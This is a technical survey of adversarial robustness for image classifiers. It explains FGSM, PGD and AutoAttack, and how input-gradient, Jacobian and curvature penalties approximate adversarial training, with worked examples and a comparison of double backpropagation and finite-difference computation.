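# Gradient, Jacobian and curvature penalties as substitutes for adversarial training

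## Adversarial loss, adversarial training and the derivatives that can stand in for them

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person would notice little or no difference. The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on altered inputs with their correct labels. This is slow because the training program has to search for new alterations to every batch of images as the network changes. An alternative that needs less computation keeps the original inputs and adds a sensitivity penalty, a term in the training loss that increases when derivatives with respect to the input are large or change quickly. If the loss barely changes around an image, a small alteration should do little harm.

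### The adversarial loss

Szegedy and colleagues, who drew attention to adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013, looked for the smallest perturbation that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. Random sampling around an image rarely turned one up, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) recounts, so they ran a numerical optimizer instead. Most later work turns the question round. It fixes the size of the perturbation and asks how much damage the attacker can do. Write ℓ(x) for the loss at an input x with its correct label, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The adversarial loss is then

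max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ),

where δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget. The norm matters as much as the number. In the ℓ∞ norm, which measures only the largest change to any coordinate, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 levels, all at once. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, so a large change to one pixel uses up budget that the attacker could have spent on others.

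Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. The shift grows with n, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. Random noise has no such effect, because its contributions tend to cancel. A network they trained on digits with random changes of ±ε to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of their adversarial examples, while one they trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%.

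### Adversarial training and its inner search

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem. The inner problem is the attacker's, which is to find the δ that maximizes the loss on each input. The outer problem is to choose the weights that minimize the average of this adversarial loss over the data. This is ordinary training, except that each input is replaced by the worst version the inner search finds. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, since the gradient of the loss at a true inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the adversarial loss. Networks with kinks in their activation functions do not meet the theorem's conditions, and the search finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the paper's experiments.

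Everything then depends on the inner search. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, makes one move. It runs the network forward to get the loss, runs it backward to get the input gradient ∇ℓ (the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, not the weights), keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x)).

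Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps. It starts at a random point within the budget, moves by α along the sign of the gradient, and clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. It then recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats. PGD-K means PGD with K steps. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2 levels each and a budget of 8. Four steps can move a pixel from its original value to the limit of the budget, which leaves three to adjust the perturbation.

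A network's loss has many local maxima in that region, and there was no obvious reason to expect a few gradient steps to find a good one. The team checked by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The maxima lay far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence about what gradient methods can find, but, as the team acknowledged, it does not rule out a point with much higher loss that they fail to reach.

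Adversarial training is slow because each step of the search for an adversarial example needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, and the steps must run one after another. Training with FGSM takes roughly twice as long as ordinary training. PGD-7 adds seven forward and seven backward passes to every weight update, and the same team used 40 steps for handwritten digits. Small networks failed to learn anything useful against PGD, so the defence also needs larger networks. Testing is slow too. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports attacks on only a quarter of the test images because one adversarial example takes dozens of passes.

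### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack, and it can be interpreted only if the attack and the budget are known. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack may have missed one, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy. At a budget of 8/255, the same network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

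Accuracy under two attacks can differ by far more than ten points. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a published CIFAR-10 defence that kept 89.48% accuracy under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss but 0.00% under an attack on a different loss. Such gaps are typical of gradient masking, in which gradients become uninformative but adversarial examples still exist.

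Their remedy was AutoAttack, four attacks with settings fixed in advance:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls.
- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search on another objective, the gap between the correct logit and that of a chosen wrong class, divided by a measure of the spread among the top logits. (Logits are the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities.) Multiplying every logit by a constant leaves this objective unchanged, whereas it can flatten the gradient of the cross-entropy to nothing.
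- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes up to 5,000 random trials and looks only at the scores that come back.

Under AutoAttack, an input counts as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. On 49 deterministic models from published defences, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten points in 13 cases. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It remains the standard tool behind the RobustBench leaderboard, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

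Any substitute for adversarial training has to compete with the figures on that leaderboard. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models there at 8/255 in ℓ∞. They average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the most robust model reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. Robustness also lowers clean accuracy, by about 7.6 points on average compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

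### What the derivatives measure

Penalties avoid the search by using information at, or close to, the clean input. The Taylor expansion shows what there is to use:

ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

The second term is the change in the loss that the slope predicts. The third corrects for curvature using the input Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input.

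A classifier with two inputs and two classes, A and B, is enough to put numbers on all of this. Let its logits be

z_A = 2x₁ − x₂ and z_B = −x₁ + 3x₂.

At x = (1, 0.5), where the correct class is A, the logits are 1.5 and 0.5. Class A has a margin of 1 and a probability of 0.731, so the loss is 0.313. The input gradient is (−0.81, 1.08), so the loss rises when x₁ falls or x₂ rises.

To first order, an attacker with budget ε can raise the loss by at most ε times the dual norm of the gradient, where the dual depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves each coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The contributions add up, so the increase is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which is its ℓ1 norm (1.88 here). With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker moves straight along the gradient and the increase is ε times its ℓ2 norm (1.34),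 so ℓ2 is dual to itself.

For an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 the worst perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1). It cuts the margin from 1 to 0.3, and class A still wins. At a budget of 0.2 the margin falls to −0.4 and the prediction flips. FGSM finds the worst point exactly in both cases, as it does for any linear two-class model of this kind. The first-order estimate of the loss is less exact:

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
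|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss | 0.554 | 0.913 |
| Estimate from the gradient | 0.502 | 0.690 |
| Estimate from gradient and Hessian | 0.550 | 0.882 |
| Local linearity error γ | 0.053 | 0.223 |

The last row gives the largest gap within the budget between the true loss and its first-order prediction. Doubling the budget doubled the slope's contribution but multiplied the error by about four, as expected when the leading error is quadratic in δ. A penalty that works at a small budget may therefore work poorly at a larger one.

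The four families of penalty act on different parts of the expansion. A gradient penalty shrinks ∇ℓ, and with it the second term. A Jacobian penalty acts on J, the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every input, whose rows in the toy model are (2, −1) and (−1, 3). The gradient is ∇ℓ = Jᵀ(p − y), where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so it can become small simply because the network is confident. Multiplying both logits by ten leaves every decision of the toy model unchanged, but it reduces the ℓ1 norm of the gradient at x from 1.88 to about 0.003 while increasing every entry of J tenfold.

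Curvature penalties act on the Hessian H. In the toy example its eigenvalues are 4.92 and 0, so the loss curves sharply along the direction (3, −4) and not at all perpendicular to it. The logits are linear, so all of this curvature comes from converting them to probabilities and taking the logarithm. The fourth family penalizes γ, which covers both the Hessian term and the remainder over the whole allowed region instead of at one point. But γ is also a maximum, so computing it again requires a search. The gradient can also be large even when γ is small. The loss an attacker can reach is at most ℓ(x) plus ε times the dual norm of the gradient plus γ, so a defence needs both added terms to be small.

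A Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on how fast a function's output can change per unit change of input, either over a region (local) or everywhere (global). It therefore gives a guarantee about nearby points that derivatives at a single point cannot. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) explains that if the logits have global constant L in the ℓ2 norm, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than the margin divided by √2·L can change the prediction. Such a proof is called a certificate. In the toy example, L is 3.62, which certifies a radius of 0.195, while the actual distance to the decision boundary is 0.2. For a deep network, the certified radius is rarely so close to the true distance, because the slope varies across inputs and L must bound the steepest slope.

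Papers disagree on whether the linear picture holds for real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the exact linear pieces of networks along straight lines through the input space. A clean image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. The paper presents this as a refutation of the linear explanation. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, found that the first-order term dominated in their experiments. Both can be right, since a path may cross many pieces whose slopes hardly differ. In practice, whether the linear picture holds probably depends on the size of the budget. Mądry and colleagues found that harmful perturbations aligned less and less with the gradient as the budget grew, and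 some pointed against it.

### Where the idea came from

The first of these penalties predates adversarial training by more than twenty years. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, added a term that penalized changes in the output under small changes in the input, to improve accuracy on unseen characters. They called the method double backpropagation and reported gains on further architectures and test sets in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992). Flake and Pearlmutter, in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, wrote the extra term as the squared length of the input gradient and derived an efficient way to train on a wider class of such terms. After 2013 the idea returned as a defence. According to *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data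 Gradient Regularization* (2016), early versions used approximations because differentiating the gradient with respect to the weights was difficult. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived a gradient penalty from the min-max problem and thought it was the first general method of its kind for complex models, overlooking double backpropagation. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, credited Drucker and Le Cun, replaced their quadratic loss with cross-entropy, and tested the penalty against FGSM and other attacks.

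## Why penalizing the input gradient resembles single-step adversarial training

Single-step adversarial training and input-gradient penalties both approximate the loss near a clean image as a linear function of the perturbation. Adversarial training uses that linear function to choose a perturbation, then computes the true loss at the perturbed image. A gradient penalty uses the linear function's value instead of the true loss. When the approximation is good, the two objectives are nearly equal and change the weights in nearly the same way.

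### The first-order equivalence

To first order, the worst perturbation v within a budget ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the input gradient, written ‖∇ℓ‖∗:

max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + v) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗,

with an error of order ε² where the loss is smooth.

Lyu and colleagues derived the perturbation that reaches this maximum for any ℓp budget. Writing g for the input gradient, its i-th coordinate is

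vᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

As p goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero and the bracket becomes 1, leaving the FGSM step, which corresponds to an ℓ1 penalty. Setting p = 2 gives the ℓ2 attack and an ℓ2 penalty. As p approaches 1, the attack perturbs only the coordinate with the largest gradient, and the penalty depends only on that coordinate. Lyu and colleagues disliked both extremes. They considered the ℓ1 penalty unnatural because it treats some directions differently from others, and they ran most of their experiments with p = 2.

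The weight on the penalty depends on how much clean loss the training objective keeps. If a fraction α of the objective is clean loss and the rest is loss at the attacked point x + v, then

α ℓ(x) + (1 − α) ℓ(x + v) ≈ ℓ(x) + (1 − α) ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗.

Goodfellow and colleagues used α = 0.5 in all their experiments, which gives a weight of ε/2. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this case for any norm. Training on the average of clean and FGSM loss amounts to an ℓ1 penalty of weight ε/2, and training with ℓ2 attacks amounts to an ℓ2 penalty of the same weight. They identify the ℓ2 penalty with double backpropagation, although the original method squared the norm. With α = 0, the network trains on attacked loss alone and the weight is ε. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) derived this version in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* and called the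 penalty total variation, a term from image processing for the average size of a gradient. A penalty of weight 0.01 may therefore correspond to a budget of 0.01 or 0.02, a difference that is easy to miss when comparing papers.

### A worked example

Logistic regression shows how good the approximation is, because its adversarial loss has an exact formula. The model computes a weighted sum of the inputs, and its loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin in favour of the correct class. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where w is the vector of weights, so Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the adversarial loss as ln(1 + e^(−m + ε‖w‖₁)).

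If a model has 3,072 inputs, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight has size 0.01, then ‖w‖₁ is 30.72. At a margin of 2, the model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.119, so the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient is 0.119 × 30.72, or 3.66. The table compares the true rise in loss with the rise this gradient predicts.

| Budget | Fall in margin | Predicted rise in loss | True rise in loss |
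|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.120 | 0.0144 | 0.0151 |
| 8/255 | 0.964 | 0.115 | 0.177 |

The gradient term underestimates the increase in loss by 5% at the smaller budget and by 35% at the larger one. The score is linear in the inputs, so the whole gap comes from the logistic loss, which rises more steeply as the margin falls. At 8/255, the second-order term accounts for 0.049 of the missing 0.062. A deep network has the same curved loss, but its scores are also nonlinear in the inputs, so its error can be larger.

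The example also shows how a gradient penalty differs from ordinary weight decay, which would add a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss regardless of the margin. The gradient penalty multiplies ‖w‖₁ by the probability of the wrong class, so it shrinks as the model becomes more confident. The exact adversarial loss also shrinks, because ε‖w‖₁ is inside the logarithm. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the effect of this difference on handwritten digits, where adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but ℓ1 weight decay on the first layer was too strong even at a coefficient of 0.0025. The weight decay left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training set.

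### Why the weight updates match too

Two objectives can have similar values but different gradients with respect to the weights. FGSM training also seems to simplify the weight gradient by treating the adversarial example as a fixed input, even though the perturbation depends on the weights.

In fact this shortcut is what makes the updates agree. Ororbia, Kifer and Giles, in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, differentiated the penalty with respect to the weights. For the ℓ1 norm, let s = sign(∇ℓ). The derivative of ‖∇ℓ‖₁ is then the rate at which the weight gradient ∇_w ℓ changes as the input moves along s, with s held fixed. A finite difference over a short step φ estimates it:

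∇_w ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ ≈ [∇_w ℓ(x + φs) − ∇_w ℓ(x)] / φ.

The point x + φs is an FGSM example of size φ. Adding λ times this estimate to the ordinary weight gradient gives the full update direction,

(1 − λ/φ) ∇_w ℓ(x) + (λ/φ) ∇_w ℓ(x + φs).

Setting φ = ε and λ = ε removes the clean term, so the model trains only on attacked inputs. Setting λ = ε/2 instead weights the clean and attacked terms equally, as Goodfellow and colleagues do. The weights ε and ε/2 are the same as in the Taylor expansion, but here they appear in the updates.

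Ororbia and colleagues concluded that several earlier defences had been optimizing a gradient penalty. These included the original practice of mixing adversarial examples into the training data and the method of Lyu and colleagues, who linearized the loss to choose the perturbation but then trained on the true loss at the perturbed point. Lyu and colleagues had regarded this as an approximation to their penalty. The two papers therefore unify much the same family of methods, one starting from the objective and the other from the update. The stronger claim, that these methods "actually optimize" the penalty, holds only as far as the finite difference is accurate. With a step of 8/255, the finite difference includes the effect of curvature along the step, which a penalty computed from the derivative at x leaves out.

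One could instead treat the perturbation as a function of the weights and backpropagate through it during training. In principle, this changes almost nothing for FGSM, because the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tried such a variant and found no significant difference except that it took longer to compute.

### A soft budget gives a squared penalty

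Many gradient penalties square the norm, which the argument so far does not explain. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, obtained the square by changing the attacker's budget. A hard budget makes distance free up to ε and forbids anything beyond, so it can miss an adversarial example that lies just outside. They allowed perturbations of any size, at a cost that grows with the square of the distance. The attacker then maximizes

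ℓ(x + v) − ‖v‖² / (2δ),

where δ is a positive number, not a perturbation. A larger δ makes distance cheaper.

Suppose the loss is twice continuously differentiable and its curvature nowhere exceeds C. A perturbation of length r can then raise the loss by at most rG + ½Cr², where G is short for ‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗. After the cost, the attacker's gain is at most

rG + ½Cr² − r²/(2δ) = rG − ½(1/δ − C) r².

If δC is below 1, the bracket is positive and the right-hand side is a parabola with a peak, at r = δG/(1 − δC). Substituting this r gives a maximum gain of

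½λG², with λ = δ/(1 − δC).

The loss plus ½λ‖∇ℓ‖∗² is therefore an upper bound on what the attacker can achieve. If δC reaches 1, curvature adds to the loss at least as fast as the cost takes away, and the bound becomes infinite. (Finlay and Oberman print the remainder without its factor of ½, but their λ requires it.)

In the toy model with two inputs, the maximum curvature of the loss in the ℓ2 norm is C = 6.25, so δ must be below 0.16. At the point (1, 0.5), where G = 1.34, setting δ = 0.1 gives λ = 0.267 and an upper bound of 0.241 on the attacker's gain. The attacker's best gain is actually 0.212. Leaving out C would give 0.090, less than half the actual gain.

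During training, a squared penalty weights each image in proportion to its gradient norm, whereas an unsquared penalty weights all images equally. The attacker's best distance in this bound is λG, so images with larger gradient norms also face larger perturbations.

Finlay and Oberman point out that a practitioner can choose λ without knowing δ or C. This still assumes that C stays below 1/δ during training, but C depends on the weights, and penalizing gradients at the training images does nothing directly to keep it below that bound as the weights change. The proposition also does not strictly apply to the ReLU networks on which they tested the method, because these networks have kinks where second derivatives do not exist.

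### Why random noise is so much weaker

Training on randomly perturbed images also amounts to a squared penalty, but this one comes from the second-order term of the expansion. The first-order term averages to zero when the noise has zero mean. If the noise is also independent across coordinates, with variance η² in each, the leading effect is to add η²/2 times the sum of the loss's second derivatives in each coordinate.

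Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, simplified this for small noise. The second derivatives of a squared-error loss split into the squared first derivatives of the network's outputs and a part proportional to the error in those outputs. At the minimum, each output equals the average target for its input, so the errors cancel on average, leaving a squared ℓ2 penalty on the derivatives of the outputs. The same argument works for cross-entropy, except that each squared derivative is divided by y(1 − y), where y is the predicted probability.

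Strictly, then, noise does not penalize the gradient of the loss, although Finlay and Oberman cite Bishop for that equivalence. The two penalties agree in the simplest case, a two-class network whose predicted probabilities match the true class frequencies, but can otherwise differ. In that case, the squared loss gradient averaged over the labels and Bishop's term both equal y(1 − y) times the squared gradient of the logit.

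The more important difference is that random noise is much weaker than an attack. In the logistic example, moving each input by 1/255 in a random direction raises the expected loss by about 0.00000025. The worst perturbation of the same ℓ∞ size raises it about 60,000 times as much, or about 11,000 times as much at 8/255. The effect of noise scales with ε² times the sum of squared weights, which is 0.31 here, while the effect of the attack scales with ε times the sum of absolute weights, which is 30.72. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar contrast in practice. A network they trained on digits with uniform noise of up to 0.25 per pixel misclassified 90.4% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network with no defence.

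### How closely trained networks agree

Lyu and colleagues had used the link between gradient penalties and adversarial training but had not compared the two experimentally. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made that comparison on CIFAR-10, using small networks with six convolutional layers and one linear layer. The training methods were ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient penalties, adversarial training with single-step ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, adversarial training with PGD-7, and a cross-Lipschitz penalty, which acts on the differences between the gradients of the logits. They varied the strength of each method and recorded clean accuracy, average gradient norm, and vulnerability, defined as the share of test images whose predicted class an attack could change.

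The ℓ1 penalty gave almost the same curves as training on ℓ∞ attacks, and the ℓ2 penalty almost the same as training on ℓ2 attacks. On a plot of accuracy against vulnerability, all of these methods fell on nearly one curve, including PGD, which has no first-order formula. Only the cross-Lipschitz penalty did clearly worse, at high strengths. Vulnerability also closely followed the average gradient norm, whichever method was used to train the network. Other attacks changed the level of vulnerability but barely changed the shape of the relation.

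The choice between ℓ1 and ℓ2 made little difference, although Lyu and colleagues had worried about the ℓ1 norm. The two norms were almost proportional across the trained networks, so lowering one lowered the other. The strengths had to be rescaled before the comparison, because an ℓ2 budget must grow with the square root of the number of inputs to allow the same typical change per pixel.

These results are for an attack of 0.5% of the pixel range, which is about 1.3 of a pixel's 255 levels and less than a sixth of the usual 8/255. In the logistic example, the linear prediction is within 7% of the true value at that size, so one should expect close agreement, and the experiment provides little evidence about budgets where the prediction fails. At larger budgets the methods can differ sharply, because single-step training sometimes produces a network that resists FGSM but is vulnerable to PGD.

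Another measurement weakens the first-order explanation even for small attacks. On CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 pixels a side, the average rise in loss under attack, divided by the budget, was about twice the gradient norm at the clean image, so the first-order formula predicted only about half the damage. The gradient norm was still a good indicator of damage, since the two rose and fell together. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that this underestimate may be why PGD training works better than FGSM training in practice. A penalty computed only at the clean point also misses the additional damage.

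Recent theory supports the equivalence in the limit of small budgets. For binary classification with suitable losses, adversarial training is exactly ordinary training plus a penalty, which *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) calls the adversarial total variation. This penalty averages how far the network's output can move in the wrong direction within the budget. At any budget above zero, it depends on the whole region around each input, and it becomes a gradient norm only as the budget shrinks to zero.

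*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the data and a two-layer ReLU network grow, and the budget and weight decay shrink together, training selects a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. If several qualify, it selects one that minimizes the average dual norm of the input gradient (ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks) plus a measure of complexity. This is the gradient of the network's output, not of the loss, and the theorem covers a close variant of adversarial training, not the standard min-max form with cross-entropy. The experiments use the standard form. In ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, adversarial training with a small budget lowered the ℓ1 norm of the gradient significantly and left clean accuracy about the same. Published ResNet-50 models for ImageNet showed the same pattern.

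They also found that ℓ∞ training, unlike ℓ2 training, concentrates the gradient on fewer pixels. The attack norm therefore affects the network's gradient, even though Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw almost no effect on robustness at small perturbation budgets.

### How image size affects the gradient

If vulnerability follows the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, it can grow with the number of inputs, d. Goodfellow and colleagues' early linear analysis predicted damage proportional to d, assuming that the average weight stays the same size as d grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this assumption by accounting for standard initialization, which gives a neuron with d inputs random weights of typical size 1/√d to keep its output from growing with d. An ℓ∞ attack adds up d contributions of that size, so the damage grows as d/√d = √d.

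They proved that the same rate holds for a wide class of deep ReLU networks at initialization. Each derivative of a logit is a sum over all the paths from one input to that logit. Wider layers create more paths but also start with smaller weights. These effects cancel, so the expected square of each derivative is 1/d at any depth or width. The proof assumes that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs independently of the weights, and it leaves out residual connections. Average pooling, which replaces neighbouring values with their mean, makes the gradients smaller.

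Training could in principle remove this dependence. To test this, the team enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, then trained networks with equal parameter counts on each size, using PGD at various strengths. The test attack was 0.08% of the pixel range, or a fifth of one level. After training, the ℓ1 gradient norm on held-out images still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it, although accuracy did not depend on image size (gradients on the training images behaved differently). Stronger PGD training slowed this growth and eventually stopped it, but accuracy began to fall at about that point.

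Copying pixels adds no information, so the extra vulnerability in this test must come from the networks. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) offers a compatible explanation, that vulnerability grows with the gap between the number of input dimensions and the number of directions in which the data actually vary. Its networks distinguished dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. As resolution increased, vulnerability rose while the estimated number of these directions hardly changed.

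*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test on real images, which covers 192 networks and resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels a side. Adversarial examples became easier to make as resolution rose, including in adversarially trained networks, but the rate varied. If √d scaling held, the mean squared distortion needed for a successful attack would fall by a factor of 39 over that range. On photographs of vegetable seeds, the distortion needed for attacks to succeed on 90% of correctly classified images fell by a factor of 30 for an adversarially trained EfficientNet, but by only 4.4 for one that compressed its inputs as JPEGs. Most of these networks started from pretrained weights, so a rate derived for random weights need not apply. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the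 trend comes from the geometry of high-dimensional data or the architecture of the networks.

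## Computing an input-gradient penalty by double backpropagation or finite differences

Training a network requires the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. A gradient penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so training with one requires a second derivative. Double backpropagation computes this second derivative exactly, while finite differences estimate it from the loss at two nearby inputs. Finite differences take less time and, in Finlay and Oberman's experiments, also produced more robust networks.

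### Double backpropagation

With the penalty λ‖∇ₓℓ‖₂², one training step has four stages:

1. Run the network forward on the image x and compute the loss ℓ.
2. Run it backward from the loss to the pixels to get the input gradient g = ∇ₓℓ, and record every operation along the way.
3. Add λ‖g‖₂² to the loss.
4. Differentiate the sum with respect to the weights.

*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) treats the recorded computation as a network of twice the depth, made up of the forward pass followed by the original backward pass. The last stage is then ordinary backpropagation through this longer network. Each weight appears in both halves, so its gradient has a contribution from each.

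The derivative of the penalty is

∇_w ‖g‖₂² = 2 (∂g/∂w)ᵀ g,

where ∂g/∂w is the matrix of mixed second derivatives, which give the change in each entry of the input gradient per unit change in each weight. For a network with 10 million weights and the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, this matrix has about 31 billion entries. Double backpropagation never builds it and computes only its product with g.

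A model with one weight shows both contributions. Let the loss be ln(1 + e^(−wx)), with w = 2 and x = 1. The probability of the wrong class is s = 0.119 and the input gradient is g = −ws = −0.238. Its derivative with respect to w is

−s + wx·s(1 − s) = −0.119 + 0.210 = 0.091.

The first number comes from the backward half, where w multiplies the signal on its way to the input, and the second comes from the forward half, where w affects the model's confidence. The derivative of g² is therefore 2 × (−0.238) × 0.091, or −0.043, which is negative, so minimizing the penalty increases w. A larger w makes the model's score steeper, but it also makes the model more confident, which shrinks the gradient of the loss. In this model, the gradient shrinks as w grows whenever the margin wx exceeds about 1.28.

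Most of the computing time goes into applying each layer's linear map or its transpose. Etmann counts 2L − 1 such operations for an L-layer network without a penalty and 4L − 1 with one. Double backpropagation also uses more memory, because ordinary training stores the forward activations but can discard the backward signals after use, while double backpropagation must keep both. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (Karakida, Takase and colleagues, 2022) describes the same overhead for penalties on weight gradients.

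Measured times vary more than you would expect from the count. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that double backpropagation slightly more than doubled the time per batch. In Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 experiments, training took 9.89 hours with double backpropagation and 2.06 hours without it.

Double backpropagation also requires software support. *Chainer* (2019), a paper on the deep learning framework of that name, explains that the backward rule of every operation must itself consist of differentiable functions, and that a naive implementation creates circular references that waste memory. In PyTorch, the option `create_graph=True` records the backward pass so that a program can differentiate it.

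The logits of a ReLU network are linear within each region of input space, so their input derivatives are constant inside a region and jump at its edge. Etmann shows that the penalty still varies with the weights inside a region, so its gradient can still guide training, but the penalty can jump when a unit switches on or off. Averaging over a batch smooths these jumps, and smooth activation functions avoid them.

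### Finite differences

The length of the gradient is the slope of the loss in its steepest direction. Finlay and Oberman estimate this slope by taking a short step in that direction and measuring how much the loss rises:

1. Compute the input gradient g and divide it by its length to get a direction d = g/‖g‖₂ (or zero, if g is zero).
2. Detach d, which means treating it as a constant from here on.
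3. Compute the loss at x + hd, where h is the step size.
4. Use the squared difference quotient as the penalty: ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)².

Ordinary backpropagation then gives the weight gradient. Detaching d introduces no first-order error because d always has length 1, so any small change in it is perpendicular to g and leaves their product unchanged.

For an ℓ∞ budget, they use d = sign(g)/√N, which also has length 1, where N is the number of inputs. The quotient then estimates ‖g‖₁/√N, so its square estimates ‖g‖₁²/N, and the penalty strength λ has to compensate for the factor 1/N. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of h = 0.1 changes each CIFAR-10 pixel value by 0.0018, less than half the spacing of 1/255 between adjacent levels.

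Write Q for the quotient. With the penalty λQ², the full weight gradient is

(1 − 2λQ/h) ∇_w ℓ(x) + (2λQ/h) ∇_w ℓ(x + hd).

This is the update that Ororbia and colleagues derived, except that its weights depend on Q, so the perturbed point gets more weight for images with a steeper loss.

Finlay and Oberman report that finite differences were about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, finite differences cut training time from 9.89 hours to 5.15. The two methods need roughly the same number of layer operations to penalize input gradients, so the saving probably comes from lower memory use and better-optimized software. For penalties on weight gradients, finite differences also need fewer operations. Karakida and colleagues count about 6L matrix multiplications for a network with L layers, compared with 9L for double backpropagation,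 and their ResNets trained more than twice as fast with finite differences.

### What a larger step adds

An exact gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of a training image. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-Norm Double Backpropagation Adversarial Defense*, give this as the reason why double backpropagation is not enough to stop adversarial examples. A finite difference reaches further. For a smooth loss,

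(ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h ≈ g·d + ½h dᵀHd,

so the quotient contains the slope plus some of the curvature along d. In the one-weight model, where the true slope is 0.238, the quotient is 0.241 for h = 0.01 and 0.260 for h = 0.1.

Finlay and Oberman consider the error of the finite-difference quotient an advantage. They define ω(h) as the largest amount by which the loss exceeds its first-order prediction, over all inputs and all perturbations up to size h. This quantity is closely related to the local linearity error γ. The error of the quotient is at most ω(h)/h, and they argue that minimizing the penalty therefore also reduces ω(h).

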